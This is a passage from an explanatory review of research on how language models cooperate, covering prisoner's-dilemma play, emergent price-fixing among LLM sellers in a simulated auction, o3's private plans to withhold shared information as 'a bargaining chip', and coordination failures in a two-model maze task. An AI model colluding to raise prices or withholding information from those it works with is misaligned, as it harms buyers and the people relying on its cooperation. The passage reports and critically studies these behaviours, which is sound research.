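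Even within one group, a single cooperation rate reflects the opponents as much as the model. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after its opponent had defected. It would therefore look very cooperative with a partner that always cooperates, but with one that always defects, it would look about as selfish as GPT-5 Nano from the second round on. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so its rate would be low with any partner.

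Models that otherwise look similar behave differently in the last round. A player can't be punished for defecting in round ten, so a purely self-interested one should defect then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

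Cooperation also changes from one version to the next. OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Any general claim about whether language models cooperate will therefore depend on which models the researchers tested.

### Rivals that start to cooperate

Models can also start cooperating when their instructions only give them reasons to compete. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed models in three competitive situations, including one in which firms compete on price. The models gradually began to cooperate without being told to.

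When firms cooperate on prices, their customers pay more. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. Each had to maximise its own profit over eight rounds. They could choose to send one another private messages, but the prompt included no suggestions for how to use them.

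Sellers used them to fix prices by proposing minimum prices, urging one another not to undercut, and taking turns at winning the best trade. Each trade cleared halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. If a buyer bids 90 and a seller asks 50, the price is 70. If the seller instead asks for an agreed minimum of 80, the price is 85, and the buyer pays 15 more.

OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and Grok 3 in 19%. All 13 models scored that high in some games. However, o3 was the only rater and also one of the 13 models, and its ratings reflect the agents' writing more than the buyers' losses. The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour by telling each model to act "solely as an execution algorithm" and leave risk checks to another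 system.

These sellers all benefited from high prices, but each was tempted to undercut the others. Their contest was not zero-sum, unlike a debate in which models compete for a judge's vote. Many of their messages proposed joint plans and asked the other sellers to agree, which would look cooperative in a debate. Whether such cooperation is good depends on how it affects people outside the conversation, in this case the buyers.

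### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to make cooperation as easy as possible for models with a shared goal. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other copies. A public directory listed which copy held each piece. Over 20 rounds, the copies could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy of the information. The prompt told every copy of the model to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

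Helping didn't affect the sender's own revenue, so a selfish agent would have no reason either to help or to refuse. The researchers programmed a simple policy that asked for everything missing, sent everything requested and submitted at once. It completed 204 tasks on average, and they scored the models against it.

They also ran two variations to find out why models fell short. In one, the system answered all the requests, so agents only had to make requests and submit their tasks. In the other, the system made all the requests, so agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. The table gives results for six of the eight models as a percentage of the programmed policy's output.

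| Model | Normal | System answers the requests | System makes the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini struggled with the tasks themselves. The three models above it in the table did well when others were guaranteed to answer them, so they knew how to ask and submit. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information.

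That conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. In the normal runs, it sent truthful replies to 94.6% of requests, but it did far worse when the system made the requests. The system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the volume.

The evidence against o3 is stronger. The agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. The notes may be rationalisations of choices made for other reasons, but a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent also nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the programmed policy's. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised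 output by 83%.

The results support a weaker conclusion than the question in the paper's title suggests. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no relationship with output ($r = 0.16$), and more capable models weren't reliably more or less cooperative. The most striking contrast, between o3 and the weaker o3-mini, comes from a single pair of models.

### Two halves of a maze

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, an agent could do well while ignoring the others' requests, as long as they answered its own. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by using a task in which neither model could gain by withholding information. The two models had to find a way through a six-by-six maze, each with a map that hid about half the squares. They could talk however they liked but had to agree on every move.

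Davidson and colleagues first had 32 models solve such mazes alone, either with the full map or with both half-maps. Each model then worked with a copy of itself. The score is the share of the shortest route that the pair had covered when it reached its last valid position. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, the score is 0.75.

Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, sometimes much worse. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate bigger ones. About a third of the models had trouble combining two half-maps even when working alone, but the further drop when a second copy joined came from something about the conversation itself.

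In one exchange, two copies of Grok 3 were both polite and willing to revise, but they agreed on a move into a wall because they wrote coordinates in different orders. The first copy gave positions as row and then column, and the second as column and then row. When the second reported a wall directly below the start, the first took this to mean the square to the right, which its own map correctly showed as open. The first copy apologised, accepted that the square to the right was blocked, and agreed to move down instead, where the wall was.

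Better openings prevented some of these failures. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. Pairing GPT-4.1 mini with o3 raised the score to 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first and 0.77 when o3 did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system and describing its whole map, but when GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion, o3 tended to copy that style. The score also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a second GPT-4.1 mini then took its place.

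Pairs of copies also disagreed less than mixed pairs, with 40% lower odds of any conflict after adjusting for differences in strength, but they still did worse together than alone. Some disagreements were useful. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and objected to a correct move. Grok 3 mini kept to the move and pointed out the mistake, and Gemini corrected itself. If Grok had given in to avoid conflict, as sycophantic debaters do, the pair would have gone the wrong way.

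### Why agreement in debate predicts neither result

In an answer-seeking debate, a script passes every debater's answer to the others, so no debater has to decide whether to share what it knows. That decision proved difficult in both experiments. A model that readily adopts its peers' answers could still ignore their requests for information, and this kind of debate would not reveal it.

Debaters also start from the same question and, on multiple-choice tests, the same labelled options, so if both choose option B, they mean the same thing. In the maze, the models had to work out for themselves what "(1,2)" referred to. A debater's willingness to change its answer doesn't help with that and can do harm, as when Grok 3 gave up a correct report about its own map.

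None of these studies measured how readily the same models concede in debate, so there may still be a weak relationship. But performance doesn't carry over well even between the two experiments. Pairs of o3 were among the best in the maze, with a score of 0.88, while groups of o3 were among the worst at sharing information. The payoffs may explain the difference. In the maze, an o3 agent that kept its map to itself would have failed along with its partner, whereas withholding information from the other nine agents didn't lower its own payoff.
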